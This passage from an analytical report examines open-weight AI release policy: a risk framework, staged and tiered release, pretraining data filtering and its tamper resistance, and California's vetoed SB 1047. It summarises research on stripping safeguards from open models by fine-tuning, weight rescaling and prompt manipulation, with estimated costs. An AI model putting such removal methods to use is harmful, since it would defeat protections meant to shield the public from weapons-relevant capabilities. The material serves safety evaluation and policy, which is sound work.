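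Z.AI presented the release as a benefit to defenders, and some evidence supports this. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails prevented American frontier models from helping. But the same article cites researchers who found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

The brief delay may have been the first time a Chinese laboratory publicly gave safety as its reason for delaying open weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case, in remarks that eWeek took from Reuters. Wagner has ties to Z.AI, since his organisation worked with it to write a framework for such decisions and he commented on a draft before publication.

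### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

In that framework, published in November 2026, Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four dimensions. The deployment environment is the setting where people use the model, including the oversight there. The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, from an ordinary user with ready-made tools to an organisation with resources like the developer's own. Enabling capability is what the model can do without additional safeguards, and societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. The framework has no formula for when the first three outpace resilience and make a release unacceptable. Developers make one overall judgement instead of testing each dimension separately.

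Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. Suppose a closed model becomes too dangerous at 60 points on a test of hacking skill, because above that score its host's filters, account checks and monitoring can no longer contain the risk. An open model that scores 45 at release might already be too dangerous, because a professional team could perhaps fine-tune it to 55 and share the result with anyone, without any of the host's protections.

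The framework doesn't say how far to lower the threshold. That should depend on what the developer has measured. If the developer has already tested a fine-tuned version and found the 55, it should lower the threshold by less, or it will count the effect of fine-tuning twice. The amount should also depend on the model's size. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is far too big for a home computer, but a hosting company can run it for customers who can't run it themselves.

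After assessing the risk, the developer places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows their effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and by hosting sites | Stages the release, gives access to vetted researchers and auditors, limits access to particular uses, or hosts the model while deciding about the weights |
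| Red | Beyond a red line for a particular danger, such as cyber offence or biological threats | Suspends or postpones the release until a new evaluation |

The yellow zone is the difficult one for open-weight developers because most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable end once the weights are published. A staged release can end safely in publication only if something changes along the way. The developer might learn that the model is less dangerous than it feared, make the safeguards harder to remove, or give defenders time to repair their systems. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release, but they do not assign it a zone or explain which of these conditions had changed enough after two weeks.

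One of the framework's more concrete rules is that developers should test again whenever they materially change the training data, post-training, architecture, tool use or form of release. That rule would have applied to GLM-5.3, even though its base model was unchanged. The framework leaves out loss of control over AI systems, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse than closed release does. Thinking Machines had Apollo Research test for it anyway.

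### Small steps and a growing total

Tse and colleagues also recommend the marginal-risk comparison that Thinking Machines relied on. Zhang credits the idea to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor and colleagues (2024). Tse and colleagues would use the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a model needs. A model stronger than the best closed ones would need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them could get a simplified evaluation.

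Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead because testers need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. The difference also depends on the attacker. A model that explains laboratory work in plain language might greatly help a novice but not a trained virologist. Zhang therefore recommends that developers specify the attacker before testing, whether an individual or group, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Otherwise, two companies could both report "no material risk" while assuming different attackers.

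Even with perfect measurements, the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned of can add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker using the best open model succeeds in 10% of attempts, developers regard an increase of more than three percentage points as material, and each new model adds two points.

| Release | Attacker's success rate | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
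|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | – | – |
| First | 12% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 14% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Fifth | 20% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Tenth | 30% | 2 points | 20 points |

All ten developers can truthfully report that they added no material risk, yet the attacker's chance of success has tripled. If each release may add up to *m* points, *n* releases may add up to *n* × *m*, and the method doesn't limit *n*. Imprecise tests make the problem worse, because if a test cannot detect a difference of two points, every model in the table will look the same as the one before it.

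Real progress is less even, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 shows, and large jumps are easier to notice. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed the right threshold for release. That would help, but each developer controls only its own contribution to the trend.

One alternative is to keep the baseline fixed. In the example, a limit of three points above the original 10% would allow the first release and stop the second. But if one developer ignored the limit and published a model with a 30% success rate, the fixed baseline would still prevent everyone else from publishing a model at 20%, although an attacker would have no reason to choose it over the one at 30%.

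### When an equal is already available

Thinking Machines makes this last point in defence of Inkling, arguing that models at least as strong in the dangerous fields were already available for download and that defenders already had to deal with them. If so, withholding Inkling would have deprived its users of the model and barely inconvenienced an attacker.

This is a good reason to release a model that trails other open models, but the developer of the leading model can't use it. Fasano and colleagues quote the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. At most, Z.AI could have argued that another developer would soon release an equally capable one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in November, was probably that model. If so, Z.AI could have given defenders about three months by waiting, instead of the two weeks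 they got.

A developer that cites an existing model as an equal also has to show that the two models are equal in the relevant respect. Özcan and colleagues give a case from 2025, when Anthropic flagged a potentially high CBRN risk from its closed model Opus 4 while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. They concede that general benchmarks do not align with Anthropic's undisclosed measures of risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggested. The scores missing from the Inkling post are important because a developer needs results from the dangerous field itself to support such a comparison.

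When a developer releases a model because comparable models are already available, the next developer can cite that model to justify its own release. No single company can stop this by withholding its model, so the case for restraint depends on a rule that applies to many developers.

### Stages and tiers

Özcan and colleagues proposed such a rule in July 2025, a year before either release. They would assign each model to a tier based on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open. Only credentialed researchers could download frontier models that exceed the safety thresholds but have clear scientific value. These researchers would be screened, much as UK Biobank and the genetic archive dbGaP screen people who request medical data. Other users could experiment with the models in an isolated sandbox, without access to the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that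 some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, so most of the world would have no access to them.

Thinking Machines prefers releasing a model in stages. The model could go first to a limited group through a hosted service, then to the public with monitoring, and eventually to anyone who wants the weights. Between hosting the model and publishing its weights, the company suggests letting customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. It argues for this partly by pointing to its own fine-tuning service, Tinker, but the reasoning is sound because customers can adapt the model with their own data while the host can still watch for abuse and revoke access.

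The stages also give other people time to prepare. Defenders can patch their systems and build better tools. For example, the winning team in an American government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Vetted researchers can study a model's internals to learn why its safeguards fail. Monitored public access can reveal patterns of misuse before the controls are removed.

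The two proposals differ most on who sets the conditions. Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop the risk thresholds and test methods, because formal standards bodies such as ISO move too slowly. Developers would then have to meet standards they had not written. Thinking Machines says that its stages need not end in publication and that each step should depend on the evidence. It promises a more detailed framework later, but does not yet say what evidence would justify the next step, what should halt progress, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those criteria, a staged release can easily end up following a timetable instead of the evidence, as GLM-5.3's more or less did.

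Tiers also have practical weaknesses. A researcher who downloads restricted weights holds a complete copy, and a single leak would make the weights public. Sandboxes avoid this but make some kinds of research harder. The safety institutes may disagree on the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's institute concentrates on frontier models and Singapore's on applications, and that the American institute's future was uncertain when they wrote.

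### Who made the decisions

Neither release was subject to a rule like the one Özcan and colleagues had in mind. Thinking Machines and Z.AI each chose what to test, judged the results and decided when to publish. Inkling's outside testers examined a broader range of dangers than the reviewers of gpt-oss, who had concentrated on OpenAI's fine-tuning method. However, readers have only Thinking Machines' summary of what the testers found. For GLM-5.3, security firms and universities used the model to look for vulnerabilities. Their work is useful evidence of what the model can do, but they were not reviewing whether its weights should be public.

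Neither the Thinking Machines post nor the account of GLM-5.3 by Tse and colleagues mentions an outsider who could have stopped or delayed the release. The post also does not discuss who would be responsible for harm done with a modified copy of Inkling. The American government's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, after the weights were public. It could warn defenders and inform decisions about later models, but it came too late for Z.AI to withhold the weights.

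## Filtered training data as a lasting safeguard

Testers got past the safeguards on both Inkling and GLM-5.3. The leading attempt at a lasting safeguard is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Researchers call this durability "tamper resistance" and measure it by how much effort it takes to remove the safeguard.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested filtering on biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They came from the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open AI research.

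### How the filter worked

The researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, then used the terms as a blocklist in a simple text search of the training data. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 91% of the total, stayed in. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Because the classifier read few documents, it used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

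O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they discarded every document the blocklist caught, without using the classifier. This removed about 8% of the data in the main phase of training and 9% in a final phase with more scientific text. For the "weak filter" model, they did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final phase, where they removed only about 5% of the data. The models had the same design and amount of training, so any difference in their biology knowledge most likely came from the filter. Companies rarely have such a clean comparison, because they would have to train an expensive model twice.

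To measure the difference, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%. So the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, although the researchers accept that discarding so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

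### What the models withstood, and what it cost

In the main attack, the researchers trained the filtered models further on the kind of text the filter had removed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on about 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The researchers mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful topics. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology. This matters to a hospital or software company that might otherwise remove a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes.

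Circuit breaking worked better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and when the attacker put worked examples in the prompt. Combining the two methods worked best overall. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the hazardous questions instead of lowering them.

An attack of ten thousand steps is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one on a *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50 in computing. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at about $200. The estimates may differ because O'Brien and colleagues report 17 hours on two processors without making clear whether that covers one attack or all four they ran. At $5 an hour for each processor, those 34 processor-hours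 would cost $170.

O'Brien and colleagues have more hope that attackers will struggle to find the right text to train on. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. But an attacker needs to collect the data only once, and nobody has measured how good the data has to be.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, measured the cost of undoing data filtering in models that work with protein sequences instead of words. They filtered viral proteins out of the training data, then trained the models on those proteins until the lost ability came back. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the computing cost between $47 and $79. Most of the data is already public, so obtaining it was not a second barrier. The computing needed rose at least threefold between the 650-million-parameter model and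 the largest one, which suggests that filtering may be harder to undo in bigger models.

Filtering would have to be much harder to undo to stop a rich attacker. If the cost of undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the $50 attack would cost about $7,000 on a model with a trillion parameters. Larger models may also need more text, as the protein models did, but OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget when it tested gpt-oss.

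### What filtering cannot remove

A model can use information it is given even if that information was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions with Claude's help and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models then did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every safeguard the researchers tried. Anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search better than novices and that the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test on large models.

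Filtering also seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, and those facts come from a small set of documents, whereas it can be rude or compliant without special knowledge.

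Hacking is the hardest case because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. Casper and colleagues list how to separate the two as an open question. Filtering the initial training data would also not have prevented the gains in GLM-5.3, which came from later training in which the model practised that skill. The developer can leave out that practice, but the model then loses its value to defenders.

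### Why OpenAI saw no effect

The filtering that made so little difference to gpt-oss's biology scores was much milder than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Half of the papers on a subject may still contain most of the important facts, and O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly all of those facts.

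OpenAI's comparison was also much less controlled. OpenAI had no unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so it used o4-mini, a different model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered. Any other difference between the two models could have hidden the effect of the filter. Gpt-oss is also far larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models and had extensive training in reasoning, which may have helped it work out facts it had not read. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which explanation matters most, because the company did not publish the data or say exactly how much it removed.

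Wallace and colleagues conclude that an attacker may not gain much by restoring the biology text that was filtered out, because removing it made so little difference. This is somewhat reassuring about the attack, but it also means that the filter did little to keep gpt-oss safe.

### How earlier claims misled

Researchers had announced durable safeguards before. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented TAR, a method that trains a finished model to resist having its hazardous knowledge restored. In the 2024 preprint, its developers called it the first method to hold up under the rigorous testing they had considered, and claimed it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) then repeated the tests on TAR and a similar method, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using only the kinds of attack each was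 meant to withstand.

Qi and colleagues broke both RepNoise and TAR, mostly by making small changes to the tests. The original RepNoise test, for instance, always presented the training examples in the same order. When they shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times, the worst runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence.

| Weakness in the original TAR tests | What Qi and colleagues found | What a fair test should report |
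|---|---|---|
| Too few runs of each attack | The best of five runs restored accuracy on WMDP-Bio to over 60%, from about 25% | The most successful of several runs |
| A narrow range of software and settings | Standard software and slightly different settings made the attack more reliable | The tools and settings tried, and how widely the testers searched |
| One way of asking the questions | A chat format raised the first version's accuracy to over 45% before any attack | Results with several formats |
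| Too few tests of ordinary ability | Scores on school mathematics problems fell from 74% to under 5% | Results across a wide range of useful tasks |

TAR's developers released a second version that no longer failed when the question format changed, but it often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. The published paper's abstract claims resistance to "hundreds of steps". This is consistent with Casper and colleagues' finding that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of examples, while the best result other teams have confirmed is several hundred steps.

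Fine-tuning is also only one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than fine-tuning takes, and without changing the weights. Anyone reporting a test that covers only fine-tuning should state that limit.

### Checking the claim from outside

O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and their models, including the unfiltered one, but withheld the dataset of filtered training text as a precaution. The release was enough for Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, to test and dispute the central claim.

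Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the models' weights in a way that left their answers unchanged but altered how quickly they learned. They then trained each model for 293 steps on hazardous-biology questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy without rescaling and 69.3% with it, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Rescaling could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The researchers concluded that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

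Their experiment doesn't quite support that conclusion. On questions kept out of the training, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, but the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. The attack was also much shorter than the one O'Brien and colleagues used. Still, an easy change that closes more than half of the gap is a serious problem for anyone quoting the original 10,000 steps as a guarantee.

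Rosati and colleagues also proved that removing information from a model cannot guarantee slow relearning. Their simplest example is a model with one adjustable number, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is *x*, and the model's output is *ax*. If the developer releases the model with *a* = 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The error is ½(*a* − 1)², so one training step of size 1 moves *a* from 0 to 1, which makes the output always correct. Real models are far more complicated, but the example rules out a general guarantee based only on the information a model contains at release.

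This is the strongest case so far for openness. Most companies that mention filtering publish neither the filter nor an unfiltered model, so outsiders have nothing to compare the filtered model with. But openness has limits here too. Maiwald and colleagues kept their weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code private because they had shown how easily someone could undo the safeguard. A regulator might reasonably let accredited testers see such material without requiring the developer to publish it.

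### Leaving a capability out at release

Filtering withholds sensitive knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject and steers what the model learns about that subject into it. The developer can then delete the virology module, for example, before publishing the weights, and keep the complete model for approved users.

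The researchers, who work mainly at AE Studio and Anthropic, tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject. When only half of the documents had labels, deletion worked better than filtering. It reduced performance on the subject to the level an ordinary model reaches after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Real datasets are never perfectly labelled, so this could be a considerable advantage.

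However, the durability test was weak. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge with about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out a dangerous task. They don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they acknowledge that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap. Their cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the shared part of the network learned from ordinary code, so much hacking skill might remain after the module is deleted.

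Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also strengthened filtering, by repeatedly adjusting the model during initial training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous material. To restore the lost knowledge in a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, the $50 attack would cost $1,000.

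In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic called modular training promising and argued that mandatory testing should settle whether developers can reduce the risks of open models. Anthropic helped develop the method and competes with open-weight companies, but its argument is sound, because a developer that relies on a safeguard should have to show how well it works.

### What a regulator could demand

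A regulator could ask developers to measure how much time and money it takes to undo the filtering. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating means that the safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A developer could similarly report how many days and dollars an independent team with stated skills, tools and data needed to restore a dangerous ability. The dollar figure should include the cost of collecting the data, and the testers should also try supplying information to the model when it is used. They should report results for the most dangerous subjects separately, because Maiwald and colleagues found that some groups of viral proteins took much less training to recover than others.

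Even a good measurement gives only an upper limit on the cost of removing a safeguard. If testers remove it for $80, an attacker needs to spend no more than that and may find a cheaper way. If the testers fail, their result, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, applies only to the attacker they simulated and becomes less reliable as tools improve.

No developer can prove that a safeguard is impossible to remove. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. A law that required such proof would effectively ban open weights for any model that needed the safeguard to be acceptable. A law could instead require developers to measure the cost of removal, but it would still have to specify how high that cost must be. A cost of $1,000 might deter a curious teenager but would hardly deter an organised group. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet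 set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

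## The duty of care in California's vetoed SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would have covered both open and closed models. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions, and several of the best-known objections concern clauses that Wiener or a committee later changed. Both houses passed the final version in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

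### From certification to reasonable care

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers certify that a model was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Under the California Legislature's text of 16 April, a model qualified for this "limited duty exemption" if the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that it had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included enabling mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to allow a margin for safety, and a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The developer also had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. OpenAI later made a similar claim about gpt-oss, but was not required to certify it under penalty of perjury.

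A developer could also qualify for the exemption if its model scored lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a comparison model and was no more capable in general. The comparison model had to be either already exempt, or outside the bill's scope and plainly without hazardous capabilities. Small increases in risk could not accumulate under this rule, because each new model had to score lower than the one it was compared with. They can accumulate under the marginal-risk comparison that Thinking Machines used for Inkling.

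In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the exemption. It found it confusing that developers could certify a model before training it. It also saw little sense in fully exempting some models from a bill that treated all models above a certain size as inherently risky. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which complained that a developer could not train a model without the certificate and could not justify the certificate without training the model. The Chamber was wrong about the first part, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it took the bill's precautions. But a certificate for an untrained model would have been mostly guesswork, so the committee had good reason to drop it.

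The June version instead required every developer of a covered model to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. In August Wiener replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains the new standard in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Because this standard concerns the developer's behaviour rather than how the model will turn out, a company that tested thoroughly but was unlucky would have had a better defence under the August wording. The ban on release still depended on the risk itself.

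The final bill would have required a developer, before training, to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. Before release, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It would also have to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, including harm from altered copies, and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. Tracing them would be hard when the model runs on someone else's computer, though the bill required this only as far as was reasonably possible.

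Two provisions dropped from earlier versions of the bill would have helped with the problems METR met when it reviewed gpt-oss. The April text required the protocol to name the test results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability, much like the thresholds OpenAI kept private. The final text required only a testing procedure. Calvin explains the change by saying that testing can be iterative, so a developer may not be able to list its tests in advance. That is a fair reason not to fix the tests before training, but a developer could still commit to a pass mark before it sees the scores. The June version would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill would have started audits two years earlier but made them annual, so a developer could have released a model before any auditor had looked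 at it.

### Which models and copies the bill covered

A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The Assembly committee estimated that this computing threshold was roughly ten times what any model existing in June 2024 had used. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, with the approval of a board that included a member of the open-source community. It could not change the dollar amounts, which rose only with inflation.

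If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million. At that price, the number of operations would have decided whether a fine-tuned model was covered. The $10 million floor would have mattered only if the price of computing had fallen by more than two-thirds.

Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A stranger then downloads them and trains the model to attack power grids.

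| Stranger's fine-tuning | Status of the altered copy | Who has duties under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| $200 of computing | Derivative, as the bill's supporters understood it | The original company |
| $20 million and 2 × 10^25 operations | Derivative | The original company |
| $40 million and 4 × 10^25 operations | New covered model | The stranger |

In the $200 case, the stranger would have had no duties under SB 1047, although attacking a power grid is a crime under other laws. The company would have had to consider such people before publishing the model, because its protocol had to describe how its tests assessed later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. If the attack did $500 million of damage, California's attorney general could have sued the company, but would have had to prove that it had broken one of its duties. The company's position would have been fairly strong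 if it had run a fine-tuning attack like OpenAI's and found little, but weak if it had tested only the version with refusals. The attorney general could have sought damages as well as a civil penalty, which for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $15 million here.

In the $40 million case, the stranger would have become a developer and had to write their own protocol before starting, which nobody planning an attack would do. The rule makes more sense for a legitimate company, such as METR's hypothetical biology start-up.

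The final text has an odd gap for cheap fine-tuning. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning stays below the limit on operations but costs *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, the $200 copy is neither such a derivative nor a covered model. This was probably a drafting mistake. In *Guide to SB 1047*, for example, the blogger thezvi interpreted the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning below $10 million. A defence lawyer would certainly have raised the gap, but it might not have mattered much in court, because the developer still had to test for modifications, and critical harms included those the original model had materially enabled.

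### The objections from open-source developers

Critics said that developers could not shut down copies they did not hold. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* noted that a developer loses control of a model once others have downloaded it. This was a reasonable worry about the April text, which defined a shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. The June amendments excluded derivatives outside the developer's control, and unmodified copies counted as derivatives. Representative Zoe Lofgren nevertheless objected to "kill switches" in an August letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that a developer had no duty to shut down a model that had left its possession, for example through an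 open release. The final text confirms this by limiting the shutdown to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the shutdown clause would have given the public no protection once others had the weights.

The complaint about liability for other people's changes remained much more valid after the amendments. Mozilla (2024) compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The comparison does not fit the final text very well, because a word processor adds almost nothing to a criminal's ability to write a note, and the August amendments made clear that a developer would be responsible only for harm its model had caused or materially enabled. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model. However, the developer would still have been responsible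 for some modifications it could neither see nor prevent.

The Assembly committee doubted that developers could vouch for a model through an amount of fine-tuning equal to nearly a third of its original training, as the bill would have required. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A threshold in the tens of millions of dollars therefore sorts projects by size and does not identify which changes are dangerous.

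Releasing developers from responsibility for cheap changes would have been worse, because those are the changes most people can afford to make. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, argued that ending a developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tunes the model would be close to having no rules for open models, because their safeguards are so easy to remove. This seems right for a model that is dangerous without its refusals, since the developer decides whether to release the weights even though it cannot control what others do with them.

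Opponents also predicted that companies would stop publishing large models. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported a fear that firms such as Meta would close their models, leaving start-ups that cannot afford to train their own with nothing to build on. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which invests in start-ups, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The final text would have imposed no duties on a start-up that trained a model for less than $100 million or fine-tuned one for less than $10 million. This exemption does not fully answer the objection, because the start-up might still lose access to the larger model. In *SB 1047*, accountableai found the feared effects on start-ups and open-weight models unconvincing.

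The bill was meant to deter companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it might also have deterred them from releasing acceptable ones. "Unreasonable risk" is a vague standard, and a cautious legal department might have preferred a hosted service, where the company could use filters and monitoring to show that it had taken care. The bill's duties were the same for both kinds of release, but open-weight developers would have found them harder to meet. Because the bill never took effect, there is no evidence of how companies would have responded.

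### The case for the bill

Supporters saw the duties as modest. Wiener argued that they would let courts enforce promises the largest companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, released by the senator's office, quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who called the approach sensible and said the risks required "legislation with real teeth". LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* also lists Anthropic, Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and former OpenAI employees as supporters. Anthropic had asked for some of the August changes, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*.

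Wiener disputed that the dangers were speculative, pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from their models. He also argued that California had to act because Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades. The bill would have applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. That might have covered a Chinese company with paying customers in the state, but perhaps not one that only posted its weights online.

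Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* responds well to the fear of new liability by arguing that AI developers already have a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, and that the bill mostly clarified what that duty meant for the largest models. The bill also let each company design the details of its own protocol. If Brookings is right, open-weight developers can still be sued after the veto, but they have less guidance about what a court would expect. The bill's main additions were written evidence, audits and a public official who could act before anyone was hurt. The power to act early matters most for open weights, because a lawsuit after the first harm cannot recall them.

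### Whether the state could have stopped a release

The attorney general could have asked for the full protocol at any time and would have received an annual statement from a senior officer of the company on the harms the model might cause and the chance that the protocol would fail to prevent them. If something had gone wrong, the state could have compared the company's conduct with these documents. Thinking Machines published far less about Inkling than the state would have received.

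Most of the checking would have come late. The developer would have had up to 30 days after release to submit its first statement, and by then thousands of people might already have downloaded the weights. Each year, an auditor hired by the developer would have checked whether the company had complied with the law, but would not have had to repeat the dangerous-capability tests. In August, legislators dropped an earlier plan for a Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee developers.

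The bill did not require a licence to release a model. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Wiener said "you don't have to get permission from the government." The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction against a release that broke the law, but would have had to learn of the danger in time and persuade a judge that the risk was unreasonable. Calvin describes the bar for an injunction as high but reachable. The attorney general would most likely have learned of the danger from an employee, because the bill protected staff who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After publication, an injunction could have stopped the company from distributing the model, but could not have recovered copies already downloaded.

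Judges would also have had little to measure a developer's care against. They could have considered, among other factors, how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. But few developers have tested a model the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, so a court that followed common practice might have accepted much weaker tests.

SB 1047 would at least have made responsibility after a release clearer than it was for gpt-oss, Inkling or GLM-5.3. Its duty to take care over safeguards extended to derivatives that the developer did not control. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) described the bill as covering harm from models that developers "directly control", but that limit applied to the shutdown and incident-reporting requirements.

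### The veto

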